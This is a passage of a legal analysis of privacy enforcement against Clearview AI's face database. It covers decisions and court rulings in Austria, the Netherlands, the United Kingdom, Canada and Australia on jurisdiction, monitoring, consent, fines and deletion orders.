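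EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) summarises the authority's reasons. Clearview had used the complainant's photographs for a completely different purpose from the one for which they were published, and had stored them permanently. It had also turned the complainant's face into biometric data, though no exception allowed this. The authority added that even if some of the data were not biometric, the complainant's privacy clearly outweighed the company's commercial interests. It ordered Clearview to erase all the complainant's personal data, including the photographs, and to appoint a representative in the EU.

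The authority imposed no fine, although some press accounts list Austria among the countries that did. It also declined to impose a general ban on the processing, but said it might do so later. In noyb's *Clearview AI data use deemed illegal in Austria, however no fine issued* (2023), the group's lawyer Felix Mikolasch objected that the complainant's situation was probably the same as everyone else's in Austria. His point is hard to dispute, since Clearview had not singled the complainant out and the reasons for the decision would apply equally to anyone else there with a public profile picture.

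noyb appealed, arguing that the authority should have ordered a ban. The authority answered that the complainant had no right to one. This is a real difficulty in data protection law: a complaint concerns one person's rights, while a ban protects people who have not complained. In April 2024 Austria's Federal Administrative Court paused the case to wait for a ruling from the Court of Justice of the EU in a German dispute. That ruling, in September 2024, said that an authority need not use its corrective powers where doing so is not appropriate, necessary or proportionate. noyb argued that under the Court's case law a ban was necessary against Clearview. On 31 January 2025 the Austrian court upheld the appeal and told the authority to decide again on the ban, according to noyb's chronology of the case.

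A week later the authority asked whether Clearview had deleted the complainant's data or was still processing them. It had ordered the deletion 21 months earlier and evidently did not know whether the company had complied. The complainant could not easily find out either, because the obvious check, another access request, would mean sending Clearview a new photograph of their face. noyb's reply of 17 February 2025, the last step in the chronology, urged the authority to look into a possible criminal offence.

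A general ban would extend the order from one person to everyone in Austria. The authority would then have the same trouble as its French, Italian and Greek counterparts in making an American company comply, and checking whether Clearview had complied would be even harder.

### The Netherlands: a decision Clearview did not contest

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated on its own initiative and also received complaints. It decided the case on 16 May 2024 and announced the result on 3 September. The EDPB reports that, besides the breaches common to the earlier cases, the authority found that Clearview did not help people in the Netherlands exercise their right of access. It fined Clearview €30.5 million and issued four orders to end ongoing breaches. According to the Library of Congress, these orders effectively required Clearview to stop its current operations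 in the EU.

If Clearview disobeyed the orders, it would owe periodic penalties of up to €5.1 million in total. This is a weak threat because the cap is a sixth of the fine, and once the penalties reached it, Clearview would owe nothing more for continuing to disobey. A company that does not intend to pay €30.5 million has little reason to change its business to avoid owing €35.6 million.

Under Dutch administrative law, a company must normally object to a fine with the authority that imposed it, within six weeks, before it can go to court. Privacy Laws & Business reported that Clearview did not object and so lost its right to appeal. The decision therefore stands in the Netherlands, although no judge has examined it.

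Clearview nevertheless rejected the decision in public. It denied having an office or customers in the Netherlands or the EU, and said in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that the decision was "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable". The denial does not answer the charge of monitoring, which depends on neither an office nor customers in Europe. The complaint about due process is weak if Clearview received the decision in time to object. The claim that the decision is unenforceable is the strongest of the three, because France, Italy and Greece had all failed to collect their fines.

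Staying silent was probably sensible for the company. An objection would have cost legal fees and might have led to a Dutch judgment against it. Such a judgment might have slightly improved the authority's chances in an American court, although the fine would still have been a penalty. According to noyb, Clearview appealed only in the United Kingdom and did not challenge the French, Italian, Greek, Dutch and Austrian decisions.

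### Fining the directors

The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, seemed to expect that another fine on the company would achieve little. When he announced the decision, he said that the authority would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally for directing the violations. In his account, directors are liable if three conditions are met:

1. They know that the company is violating the GDPR.
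2. They have the authority to stop it.
3. They do not stop it, and so consciously accept the violations.

By September 2024, authorities in several countries had found against Clearview, and its lawyers had argued with some of them at length, so its directors could hardly claim that nobody had warned them. They could still say they honestly believed the GDPR did not apply. A British tribunal gave them some support in October 2023, when it ruled that the UK authority lacked jurisdiction over Clearview. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025, so this defence is less convincing for anything the company has done since.

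Authority to stop the violations would be easiest to show for a chief executive, who can order engineers to switch off a crawler. An outside board member might have only one vote. The regulator would also have to establish when each person held their post, and Hoan Ton-That, who ran the company when the Dutch decision was announced, is no longer its chief executive. Once the regulator had proved knowledge and authority, the third condition should be easy to prove because the scraping continued.

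A fine on a director would be no easier to collect in New York than a fine on the company, but it might worry the director more. A director may own property in Europe or want to work for a company that does business there, and leaving Clearview would not cancel the debt.

Wolfsen announced only an inquiry into whether such fines were possible. More than a year later, in October 2025, noyb wrote that EU authorities had still found no way to enforce their fines and bans, and it mentioned no action against a director.

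### The criminal complaint in Austria

On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported that the executives could face personal liability and jail. Such a complaint is a request to investigate, and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

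The GDPR itself does not create crimes, but Article 84 tells member states to set penalties for breaches that its fines do not cover, and these may be criminal. Austria has done so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act, which provides for up to one year in prison or a fine. In a case like Clearview's, a prosecutor would have to prove that:

1. the accused obtained personal data unlawfully;
2. they used the data, published them or gave others access to them;
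3. the people concerned had an interest in keeping the data secret that deserves protection;
4. the accused meant to enrich themselves or someone else unlawfully, or to harm those people's right to data protection.

The second point should be easy to prove because Clearview sells access to its database. The Austrian authority's 2023 decision would help with the first, although a criminal court would have to reach its own conclusion and apply a higher standard of proof. Secrecy looks harder to prove. Under the Act, nobody can claim secrecy for data that are generally available, and Clearview would answer that it copied only public photographs. The prosecutor's best reply is that the face vectors were never public, since nobody could have found them online before Clearview computed them.

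Intent would raise the same question as in the Dutch inquiry. Managers who wanted to make money did not necessarily intend to make it unlawfully, and they could again say they thought European law did not bind them. The prosecutor would also have to identify what each manager did and show that Austrian criminal law covers decisions made in New York about servers outside Austria.

Max Schrems, noyb's founder, argued that if authorities run cross-border criminal cases over stolen bicycles, they should also act when someone takes the data of billions of people. But countries can easily help one another with bicycle theft because it is a crime everywhere, whereas building a face database from public photographs may be a crime in Austria and a legal business in the United States.

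The risk could be serious for a manager who travels to Europe. Austria could issue a European arrest warrant, which is available for offences with a maximum sentence of at least 12 months. Section 63 only just qualifies. Other EU countries are normally expected to carry out these warrants, so a manager changing planes in Frankfurt might face arrest, although Germany could refuse to hand them over if the same conduct were not a crime under German law.

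A manager who stays in the United States is much safer. The extradition agreement between the EU and the United States covers offences punishable in both places by more than one year in prison, and the maximum under section 63 is exactly one year. Austria might not even be able to convict the manager, since its courts generally try an absent defendant only after investigators have questioned them and they have personally received the summons. Greece could not get anyone at Clearview to accept its papers.

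However, prosecutors can obtain an arrest warrant without a conviction. If they did, Clearview's managers might have to avoid the EU for years, giving up conferences, holidays and perhaps later jobs there. None of the fines has restricted the managers personally in this way, but they may be willing to accept it because their customers are mainly American police forces.

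## The United Kingdom: does the law reach a foreign company serving foreign police?

Clearview did not appeal the EU decisions, but it challenged the British one in court. Two tribunals have disagreed about whether UK privacy law covers the company, and the Court of Appeal in London heard the case in October 2026. No judgment had been reported by early December. More than four years after the fine, no judge has decided whether Clearview broke the law, because the courts have considered only whether the regulator had the power to act.

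### The notices of May 2022

The Information Commissioner, who heads the British data protection authority, issued two notices on 18 May 2022. One fined Clearview £7,552,800, which was €9 million converted at the exchange rate of 25 April. The other ordered it to stop obtaining and using UK residents' data from the public internet and to delete what it had, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO imposes £7.5m monetary penalty on facial recognition database company*. In November 2021 the Commissioner had warned of a fine of more than £17 million, which Computer Weekly described as the largest possible.

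The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), the main judgment in the case so far, lists the breaches the Commissioner found. Most also appear in the French, Italian or Greek decisions. Beyond these, he found that Clearview had failed to assess the risks of the processing in advance and had broken the rules on automated decisions, a charge that Italy had dropped.

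Clearview had a small market in Britain, where agencies tried the service between June 2019 and March 2020 and ran 721 searches. TechSpot's *UK privacy watchdog fines Clearview £7.5 million and orders database purge* names the Metropolitan Police, the Ministry of Defence and the National Crime Agency among the users. By 2022 all the British users had stopped using Clearview, and its lawyer, Lee Wolosky, told the press that the company did no business in the UK and was not subject to the Commissioner's jurisdiction.

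Clearview appealed on 29 June 2022 to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to regulators' decisions. The tribunal considered jurisdiction first. It heard arguments that November and ruled on 17 October 2023.

### The 2023 ruling: within reach, but exempt

The GDPR does not apply to a foreign company that falls outside its territorial scope, or whose activity falls outside its material scope, meaning the kinds of activity the law covers. The First-tier Tribunal found that Clearview, in New York, was within the territorial scope, but that its work for foreign governments was outside the material scope.

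To settle the territorial point, the tribunal had to decide whether Clearview's work related to the monitoring of people's behaviour, a phrase the GDPR does not define. It identified behaviour in part by whether the description contains a verb. "A man playing the guitar in a bar" describes behaviour, whereas "a tall man of about forty" describes appearance. The tribunal counted as behaviour where people are, what they do and say, whom they associate with, and what they carry or wear.

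The tribunal also held that a single search can be monitoring. In its view, a detective who only wants to identify a face is not monitoring anybody, but one who uses the results to work out where the suspect lives or whom he drinks with is, even if the detective never searches for him again.

Clearview's customers therefore monitored people, but the tribunal decided Clearview itself did not. Computing face vectors and storing similar ones together was "an automated, mathematical exercise" that made no use of anyone's behaviour. Clearview's processing still fell within the GDPR's territorial scope, because the GDPR also covers processing "related to" monitoring, and the customers could not have monitored people in this way without Clearview's database.

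The tribunal also had to decide whether any of the people monitored were in the UK. It thought it inevitable that the database included UK residents. A police force in Panama or Brazil was less likely to get one in its search results, but crime crosses borders, and the tribunal concluded that some monitoring of people in the UK had more likely than not taken place.

The tribunal ruled for Clearview on material scope. The GDPR exempts activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the UK GDPR contains an equivalent limit for foreign companies. Jack Mulcaire, then Clearview's general counsel, testified that all its customers carried out law enforcement or national security functions, and the Commissioner's lawyers did not challenge this. Both sides accepted that a British regulator has no authority over foreign governments. The tribunal concluded from this that Clearview's own processing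 was exempt too.

The Upper Tribunal later called that conclusion a non sequitur and found almost no reasoning behind it. Even if the Commissioner cannot fine the Brazilian police, it does not follow that he cannot fine a company that sells them something. Clearview had not argued the point in this form, since its case in 2022 was about territory.

### Four grounds of appeal

The Commissioner appealed, and Privacy International joined the case on his side. Three judges of the Upper Tribunal heard it in June 2025 and ruled on 6 October. They allowed three of his four grounds:

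| The Commissioner's ground | Result |
|---|---|
| The first tribunal was wrong to treat Clearview's customers as exempt | Succeeded |
| It was wrong to treat Clearview's own processing as exempt | Succeeded |
| It was wrong to find that Clearview does not itself monitor behaviour | Succeeded |
| It should have considered the British trial of 2019–20 | Failed |

The last ground failed because the Commissioner's lawyers left the trial out of their 77-page response to Clearview's appeal and their submissions at the first hearing, even though his penalty notice had relied on it. This may have been a missed opportunity, because British police had made those 721 searches and Clearview could not have described them as the business of a foreign state.

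### Why a private supplier does not share its customers' exemption

All three parties read the words "outside the scope of Union law" differently. The Commissioner took them to cover everything the EU has no power to regulate, including the acts of foreign governments. Privacy International took them to cover only matters that EU member states have kept for themselves, such as national security. It thought international law protected foreign governments separately. On either view, Clearview would be exempt only if international law gave it some protection of its own.

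Anya Proops, Clearview's barrister, offered a more ingenious reading, based on the principle that lawmakers do not write pointless clauses. The EU treaties already leave national security to the member states, and international law already keeps the EU out of foreign governments' affairs, so a clause that only repeated this would achieve nothing. She argued that the clause must therefore protect private companies whose work is so bound up with a state's functions that regulating them would be "back door regulation" of the state.

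On this argument, Clearview's work becomes part of a detective's work when the detective uploads a photograph. Ordering Clearview to remove British faces would change the tool the detective uses, and so interfere with policing in a country where the Commissioner has no authority.

The order would have that effect, but so would many ordinary rules about suppliers. A country that makes a carmaker redesign its brakes also changes the cars that foreign police drive, and nobody would call that an attempt to govern the police. Proops herself accepted that foreign states could do their work without Clearview.

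The Upper Tribunal adopted Privacy International's reading. It relied on rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice had interpreted the exemption narrowly. In a case about Latvian drivers' penalty points, that court held that an activity is not exempt just because it is typical of a state. In another, it held that the GDPR covered Facebook's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States, even though American security agencies might then use the data.

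The judges also could not see how the two parties' work merged. The detective uploads a picture, Clearview searches its database and sends a report, and the detective decides what to do next. They take turns, as the parties to any electronic transaction do. Clearview had also collected and indexed its pictures long before the detective uploaded anything, and Proops accepted that there was no overlap at that stage.

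International law did not help Clearview either. State immunity stops one country's courts from judging another state's official acts. It protects a private company only if the company acts as the state's servant or agent, or otherwise exercises the state's authority. Proops cited a 2007 case in which the Court of Appeal gave immunity to a bullion bank, believed to hold gold for Mongolia's central bank, because it was the central bank's agent.

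Clearview did not claim to be anyone's agent. Claiming to act for the police might have helped it share their exemption, but it would have damaged the rest of its case. Clearview had argued that its processing was not related to its customers' monitoring because it was independent of them and did not know what they did with the results.

Some of Clearview's customers are private contractors working for governments. The judges were not satisfied that these contractors share the governments' immunity. Clearview had to prove that they do, and it had not shown what tasks the contractors performed or on what terms.

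### What counts as monitoring

The 2023 ruling treated monitoring as something customers do with search results. The Upper Tribunal found that it can begin earlier, when a company collects the data. Its definition includes automatically collecting, sorting and storing data about people so that somebody can profile them later. This counts as monitoring even if nobody looks at the data, or if a different organisation does the profiling.

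The judges drew this from Recital 24, an explanatory passage at the start of the GDPR, which refers to the "potential subsequent use" of profiling techniques. Jamie Susskind, for the Commissioner, gave the example of a hotel with a security camera running in its lobby. The judges agreed that the hotel is monitoring the people who pass through, even if nobody ever watches the recording, because it keeps the camera running in case somebody needs to watch the footage later.

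Clearview answered that monitoring requires someone to analyse or use the data. Its system files pictures by face and not by behaviour, and none of its staff can see them. The Court of Appeal had lent some support to Clearview's position in *Soriano v Forensic News* (2021), a case about American journalists, when it said that merely assembling data on someone's behaviour might not be monitoring.

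The judges replied that anyone who wants to monitor people will file information by identity, because that is how they will look it up. They also noted that "might not" allows for cases where collection is enough, and that Clearview does more than collect. The evidence included 93 pages on one man. Pictures showed him smoking, performing music, holding a large number of dollar bills and carrying a handgun. Others showed him repeatedly with the same child, and more than one was a police mugshot. Clearview had gathered and sorted all of this, and would have had it ready even if no customer had searched for him.

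The hotel comparison is imperfect because a security camera records what people do in front of it, whereas Clearview copies pictures that others have taken, perhaps years earlier. The comparison fits better once Clearview's crawler has added new pictures of the same face over many visits to the web.

A broad definition might also cover companies that few people would accuse of surveillance, such as an ordinary image search engine, which automatically collects and sorts pictures of people and lets users look someone up. The difference probably lies in the company's purpose. Under the EDPB's guidelines, on which the judges relied, not every online collection of personal data is monitoring, and one must consider what the company wants the data for. Clearview's "Lunch and Learn" marketing material presented its service to police as a way to learn about people as well as identify them. That makes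 its purpose easier to prove than a general search engine's, but the judges did not say exactly where the line falls.

### The three questions before the Court of Appeal

The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, according to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo, who worked from Privacy International's written argument, sets out three grounds, which raise these questions:

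1. Does Clearview itself monitor the behaviour of people in the UK?
2. If not, does its processing relate to monitoring by its customers?
3. If so, does it still escape the law because it is part of a service to foreign states?

The answers combine as follows:

| Clearview monitors | Its processing relates to customers' monitoring | Serving foreign states exempts it | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Does not matter | Does not matter | Commissioner |
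| No | No | Does not matter | Clearview |
| No | Yes | Yes | Clearview |
| No | Yes | No | Commissioner |

Clearview must therefore win on the question of its own monitoring and on at least one of the other two questions. Privacy International opposes the company, but the Upper Tribunal described the same dependence when it considered similar arguments in 2025.

**Clearview's own monitoring.** Burt reports that Clearview again argued in October that its technology does not monitor behaviour. This argument is probably its best chance of overturning part of the ruling, because the Court of Appeal will have to decide what its remark in *Soriano* meant. The remark is not a firm precedent for either side. The court was deciding only whether Walter Soriano's claim against defendants in America was arguable enough to proceed, so it did not have to define monitoring.

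**Monitoring by customers.** In 2025 Proops argued that Article 3 should apply only to the company that does the monitoring. The same words, "related to", introduce the rule on offering goods or services to people in the EU, which she said plainly applies only to the company making the offer. She added that a foreign supplier cannot know what each customer does with its product, so it could not tell in advance whether European law applied to it.

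Proops also cited the courts' reluctance to extend laws abroad. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court refused to let the Serious Fraud Office demand that KBR, an American company with no presence in Britain, hand over documents held overseas. Proops argued that if a law can be read more narrowly, judges should read it that way, especially when the law is as burdensome as the GDPR.

The Commissioner answers that the statute in the *KBR* case did not mention foreign companies, whereas Article 3(2) was written for them. Article 3(2) also refers to "the monitoring" of people's behaviour without specifying who must be doing it. The EDPB's guidelines give the example of a Canadian app developer that monitors people in the EU and hires an American firm to maintain the app. The American firm is covered because its work relates to the developer's monitoring. Clearview can fairly object that such a firm follows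 its client's instructions, while Clearview acts for itself. But Proops conceded that her client would be in "grave difficulty" on an ordinary reading, and the Upper Tribunal saw no reason to depart from that reading.

The Commissioner's case is weaker on the evidence. The first tribunal saw no example of a particular UK resident whose picture a foreign police force had received. Mulcaire spoke only of possibilities, and the tribunal inferred the rest from the size of the database and the international nature of crime. The Upper Tribunal thought the inference reasonable. Appeal courts are reluctant to replace findings of fact, but this one has little direct proof behind it.

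**Foreign state customers.** Clearview argued in 2025 that monitoring by a foreign government is outside the law and so cannot bring anyone else within it. If Clearview itself monitors nobody, and the law must ignore its customers' monitoring, then its processing does not relate to any monitoring that the law covers. Proops accused the Commissioner of "jurisdictional hokey-cokey" for putting foreign states' activity outside the law at one stage and bringing it back in at the next.

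The Upper Tribunal replied that the foreign states remain outside the law's scope. The notices were addressed to Clearview, and the only question was whether the law covered Clearview's processing. Privacy International told the Court of Appeal that only governments can claim this protection, and that Clearview does not claim immunity for its own activities.

Clearview's argument would also leave a gap when a British police force used its service. Special rules on law enforcement data would bind the force, but if Clearview were right, neither those rules nor the GDPR would bind the company. The tribunal said this could produce "surprising results", though it did not need to decide whether they were absurd.

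Even if Clearview wins its argument about foreign states, its processing could still fall within the law because of monitoring by its private contractor customers, unless it shows that they are exempt too.

### What the Commissioner would gain by winning

If Clearview wins, the notices will lose their legal effect unless the Supreme Court takes the case and restores them. The ruling would interpret the EU's GDPR as well as Britain's. It would not bind authorities in the EU, but Clearview's managers could cite it in Austria or the Netherlands as evidence that they honestly believed the law did not apply to them.

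If the Commissioner wins, he will have established only that he was entitled to issue the notices. The case will then go back to a new panel of the First-tier Tribunal, which will keep almost all the facts found in 2023 and decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine and order were justified. Under a 2024 Court of Appeal ruling in another company's case, Clearview will have to show that the penalty should not stand.

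Clearview's warning that a deletion order could end its business would also matter most at the hearing on the merits. The Upper Tribunal has already held that such questions of proportionality belong there and have no bearing on jurisdiction.

Clearview's experience in Illinois is some evidence against the warning. After its settlement there in May 2022, the company blocked searches of every photograph whose location data placed it in the state. It also decided not to compute face vectors for pictures from servers with Illinois internet addresses, or from web addresses containing words such as "Chicago". It stayed in business. A similar filter for Britain would miss many UK residents, but it would hardly ruin the company. An order to find and delete every UK resident's data would be far more expensive, but the new panel could replace the Commissioner's order with a narrower one if it thought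 his went too far.

Under British data protection law, a company generally does not have to obey an enforcement notice while its appeal is pending. Because of its appeals, Clearview has been able to keep its images of British faces since 2022 without defying a binding order, which it could not do in France.

The Commissioner could try to collect the £7.5 million only after the merits were decided, and he would then face the American rule against enforcing foreign penalties. He would be better placed than Greece or Italy in one respect, because Clearview could not claim that it never received the decision or had no chance to contest it, but the fine would still be a penalty. In 2022 his office said it could issue more fines if Clearview disobeyed the order, and TechSpot observed that the office had no other way to enforce it.

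## Canada and Australia: orders against a company that had left the market

Clearview stopped selling in Canada and Australia while the authorities there were still investigating it. Both countries ordered it to stop collecting photographs of people in their territory and to erase the ones it had. In Canada, Clearview argued that a province has no power over a company that has left. Courts in British Columbia and Alberta rejected that argument. Unlike the British courts, they also considered whether Clearview's collection of faces was lawful.

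### What the Canadian authorities found

The federal authority and those of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec opened their joint investigation in early 2020, after press reports that Clearview was marketing its service to Canadian clients. Clearview announced in July 2020 that it was leaving Canada. The authorities continued investigating and reported in February 2021 that it had broken the privacy laws of all four jurisdictions. The federal authority separately found against the national police force for using the service.

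The laws the investigators applied are based on consent. Under British Columbia's Personal Information Protection Act, a company may not collect, use or disclose personal information without the person's agreement unless an exception applies. Its purpose must also be one a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The investigators found that Clearview met neither requirement, as the Court of Appeal for British Columbia recounts in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), the most senior ruling in Canada so far.

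They considered the data extremely sensitive, because a face identifies a person and hardly changes, because the database included children, and because Clearview had gathered billions of faces indiscriminately. They gave four reasons for calling its purpose unreasonable:

1. Clearview used the pictures for something unrelated to the reasons people had posted them.
2. It took them from websites that did not know about the collection, some of which later objected.
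3. Its use of them could harm the people shown, for instance through embarrassment or prosecution.
4. It exposed people to misidentification and data breaches, although the vast majority would never be involved in a crime.

The third reason is the weakest, because prosecuting someone who has committed a crime is not normally a reason to condemn the evidence. Clearview answered that any such harm came from the police, not from the company. The fourth reason is harder to answer because it concerns people the police have no reason to look for.

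Clearview confirmed that it no longer served Canadian clients. It said the other recommendations, to stop collecting data and to delete what it had, were unjustified and in any case impossible to follow.

### Three provincial orders

The federal authority could only make recommendations, because federal privacy law does not let it issue orders, as Samra of the law firm Gowling WLG explains. The three provincial authorities could issue orders, and each did so in December 2021. According to the law firm BLG (2025), the Alberta order required Clearview to stop offering its tool to clients in the province, to stop collecting, using and disclosing images and biometric data from people there, and to delete the images and data it already held.

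British Columbia's order had the same three parts, but it required only "best efforts" for the second and third. Before issuing it, the commissioner asked why Clearview could not screen out the province's residents, as it had already agreed to do for Illinois residents in litigation. According to Biometric Update, Clearview replied that even the Illinois measures would not "ensure compliance" with the recommendations. That is probably true, because no filter would catch every resident, but it only justifies asking for less than perfect compliance, as the commissioner did.

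Clearview challenged all three orders in court. The Supreme Court of British Columbia dismissed its case in December 2024, calling the company's claim that it could not repeat the Illinois measures a "bald assertion". The province's Court of Appeal unanimously agreed on 18 February 2026.

### Does the law still apply after a company leaves?

A Canadian province can regulate an outside company only if the company has a "real and substantial connection" to it. Clearview accepted that it had such a connection to British Columbia while it was marketing its service there. It argued that the connection ended when the marketing stopped, and that otherwise a company that once offered a free trial would be subject to the province's law forever.

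The judges answered that a regulator may make orders about the future based on past wrongdoing. They cited a case in which Quebec's securities regulator asked a tribunal in 2017 for five-year bans against people outside the province over an alleged share fraud between 2011 and 2013. Justice Colin Feasby, who heard the Alberta case, wrote that "the rule of law would not mean much" if a company could escape the consequences of an investigation by leaving.

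The harder problem was Clearview's conduct since July 2020, when it had no customers in the province but was still copying faces from it. Clearview relied on a 2004 Supreme Court of Canada case about music downloads, which looked at the locations of the content provider, the host server, the intermediaries and the end user. Clearview said that nobody had shown where the servers were, and that its end users were all elsewhere. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia thought that these locations matter much less now that people can upload and download from anywhere. It preferred a later case in which the province's courts had ordered Google to remove a company's websites from its search results. Google had no office or servers in British Columbia, but its crawler gathered information there as a key part of its business.

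Clearview also said that any contact with British Columbia was incidental because its crawler collected images regardless of location. The judges concluded instead that access to the province is essential to Clearview's business, because the company needs faces from all over the world and says it cannot exclude British Columbia.

"Essential" seems too strong. British Columbia has about 5.7 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.07%. The judgment notes an Australian tribunal's finding that Clearview had 30 billion images by 2023. If these were spread evenly over the world's population, the province's share would be:

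30 billion × 0.0007 ≈ 21 million images

Losing 21 million of its 30 billion images would hardly affect Clearview. The company wants to remain free to collect images without sorting them. But 21 million is far too many to call incidental, so the judges' conclusion holds even if this step in their reasoning is weak.

Clearview warned that, under the judges' approach, a single photograph of one person in British Columbia would bring a company under the province's law. The judges replied that Clearview's case was different because it collects systematically and on an enormous scale, but they did not say how much collection is enough. They were also not troubled that many regulators might claim power over the same company. In the securities case, the Supreme Court of Canada had endorsed the view that such overlap is "a feature, not a flaw". The judges were more worried that any company that scraped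 the whole internet would otherwise be immune from domestic privacy laws.

The Canadian test is how closely the company is connected to the province, and collecting images of faces there can be enough. A regulator therefore doesn't have to decide whether a face search amounts to monitoring someone's behaviour, the question that has occupied the British courts.

### Are photographs on social media "publicly available"?

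Clearview's main substantive defence was that it needed no consent because the pictures were already public. British Columbia exempts public information from its consent requirement only if it comes from a listed source. The relevant source is any publicly available publication, on paper or online, and the rule gives magazines, books and newspapers as examples. Clearview read this as covering every public website.

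The commissioner did not read the list of magazines, books and newspapers as covering social media, and the Court of Appeal for British Columbia found his reading reasonable. Anything added to the list has to be the same sort of thing, and the content of those publications comes mainly from their authors, while social media content comes mainly from users. Clearview objected that newspapers also post on social media and carry readers' comments on their websites, but the judges thought neither fact made readers the main authors of a newspaper.

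The other listed sources support the same conclusion. Telephone and professional directories are included, but only where people can refuse to appear. The joint investigation had made a similar point about social media, where users keep some control over what they post. Someone can delete a holiday photograph or make their profile private, but neither removes the copy on Clearview's servers.

The exemption might still cover part of the database, such as portraits from online newspapers. Clearview would then not need consent for those pictures, but it would still need a reasonable purpose. Clearview said it was helping law enforcement, but the judges agreed with the commissioner that its purpose was to make money, because a company that sells information to the police is not itself enforcing the law. They also noted that Clearview had disclaimed responsibility for any prosecutions that followed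 from its searches. In London, however, Clearview argued that its work was so closely tied to policing that regulating it would mean regulating foreign states. The two positions are hard to reconcile, although the cases involve different laws.

### Freedom of expression in Alberta

In Alberta, Clearview also argued that if the commissioner had read "publicly available" correctly, the rule itself violated the company's freedom of expression, as Scassa explains in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*. Section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects that freedom, but governments may limit it if they can justify doing so.

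Search results convey information, and a company cannot provide them without first gathering material, so a rule against copying faces can restrict the company's expression. Alberta's rule was also very broad. It required consent for nearly everything that people post online, so it restricted ordinary search engines as well as face databases.

Justice Feasby accepted the argument on 8 May 2025 and held that three sections of Alberta's act unjustifiably infringed freedom of expression. Torys' *Clearview in the Alberta courts* (2025) reports that he cut back the exception's restrictive wording as a remedy, so more online material can be collected without consent.

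The judge still refused to quash the order against Clearview, because the commissioner had also found the company's purpose unreasonable. That finding "stands on its own", he wrote in his decision, quoted in Law360's *Clearview AI loses challenge to Alberta's privacy regulatory regime* (2025).

Sookman (2025), a commentary by a Canadian lawyer, concludes that the court now allows search engines to harvest what people publish about themselves "without restrictions". That conclusion goes too far, because the rule on reasonable purposes survived and also applies to search engines. That rule may also be better than a consent rule for cases like this one, because it allows an index of faces to be treated differently from an index of web pages even when both draw on the same websites, which a consent rule does not.

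The Alberta ruling could still create legal problems for British Columbia's exception, which has similar wording. The appeal judges there did not decide whether the exception was constitutional. They said only that the Charter could not be used to interpret an unambiguous provision, so someone could still challenge the provision directly.

### An order to make best efforts

Clearview also challenged the terms of British Columbia's order, arguing that the ban on selling was unnecessary because the company had already left the market. The judges upheld the ban because, on the evidence before the commissioner, the departure was temporary and its timing suggested that the investigation had caused it.

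Clearview called the other two terms too vague to enforce, because the commissioner had not ordered the Illinois measures or said they would be enough, and had referred to "individuals" in British Columbia rather than "residents". The judges replied that privacy regulators routinely order best efforts, and that the Supreme Court of Canada had approved such wording in Charter cases because it is flexible. Since Clearview had never explained why it could not repeat the Illinois measures, they held that it was reasonable to make the company work with the commissioner and satisfy him about what it could do.

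Clearview's objection to the word "individuals" has some merit, because the order does not specify whether it covers visitors to British Columbia, such as a skier from Seattle who posts a picture from Whistler. In practice this may not matter much, because a filter like the one in Illinois, which uses location data and web addresses, would probably exclude her picture along with those of residents.

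The order's advantage is that it addresses Clearview's claim that deletion is impossible. The company could answer a demand to remove every face from a territory by saying that nobody could do it, but a demand for best efforts requires it to say what it can do and then do it. However, the commissioner may struggle to prove disobedience because only Clearview can inspect the database, and the order sets no penalty for a poor effort.

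### Where the Canadian cases stand

Clearview applied to the Supreme Court of Canada on 20 April for permission to appeal in the British Columbia case and filed its last written argument on 1 June, according to the docket of *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026). In the Alberta case, Alberta OIPC's *Judicial Reviews* (2021), a page the privacy commissioner's office has kept up to date, lists an appeal hearing for 9 October 2026. The Quebec case has moved most slowly. The Ontario Bar Association records only that the court partly granted Clearview's request for confidentiality in March 2025.

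| Province | Rulings on the order | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Two courts upheld it (December 2024, February 2026) | No reported decision on permission to appeal |
| Alberta | One court upheld it but found parts of the act unconstitutional (May 2025) | No reported ruling on the appeal |
| Quebec | None reported | Challenge apparently still open |

If the Supreme Court refuses permission to appeal, Clearview will have no further appeal in British Columbia, but the commissioner will still have to enforce his order against a company in New York. His order demands no money, so the American rule against collecting foreign penalties should be less of an obstacle for him than for the European authorities. But if Clearview objected on grounds of free expression, it could cite a Canadian judge who partly agreed with that argument.

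### Australia: an order nobody pursued

The Australian Information Commissioner investigated Clearview together with the British authority. Several Australian police forces had tried the service between October 2019 and March 2020, and Clearview said it stopped offering them the service soon after the investigation began. In November 2021 the commissioner determined that the company had collected sensitive information without consent and by unfair means. She imposed no fine but ordered the company to stop collecting images and face vectors of people in Australia and, within 90 days, to destroy those it already had.

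Clearview asked the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review the determination, arguing that Australian privacy law did not apply to it. In May 2023 the tribunal ruled that the law did apply. Clearview had no Australian customers by then, but its crawler repeatedly took images from servers in Australia, and the tribunal regarded this as carrying on business there. The tribunal also agreed that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent.

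This reasoning gives Australia a less secure basis for jurisdiction over Clearview than the Canadian approach would. If a woman in Perth posts her picture on a site that stores it on a server in Oregon, the crawler can copy it without connecting to any server in Australia. British Columbia's judges avoided this problem by giving little weight to where servers are.

Clearview withdrew from the tribunal in August 2023, which left the 2021 determination in force. On 21 August 2024, the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, announced that she would take no further action. She said Clearview had already been investigated in Australia, had faced regulators in at least three jurisdictions and was defending a class action in the United States. She was not satisfied that the case deserved more of her office's resources. She also called Clearview's practices troubling and said they were becoming more common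 as companies gathered data to train generative AI.

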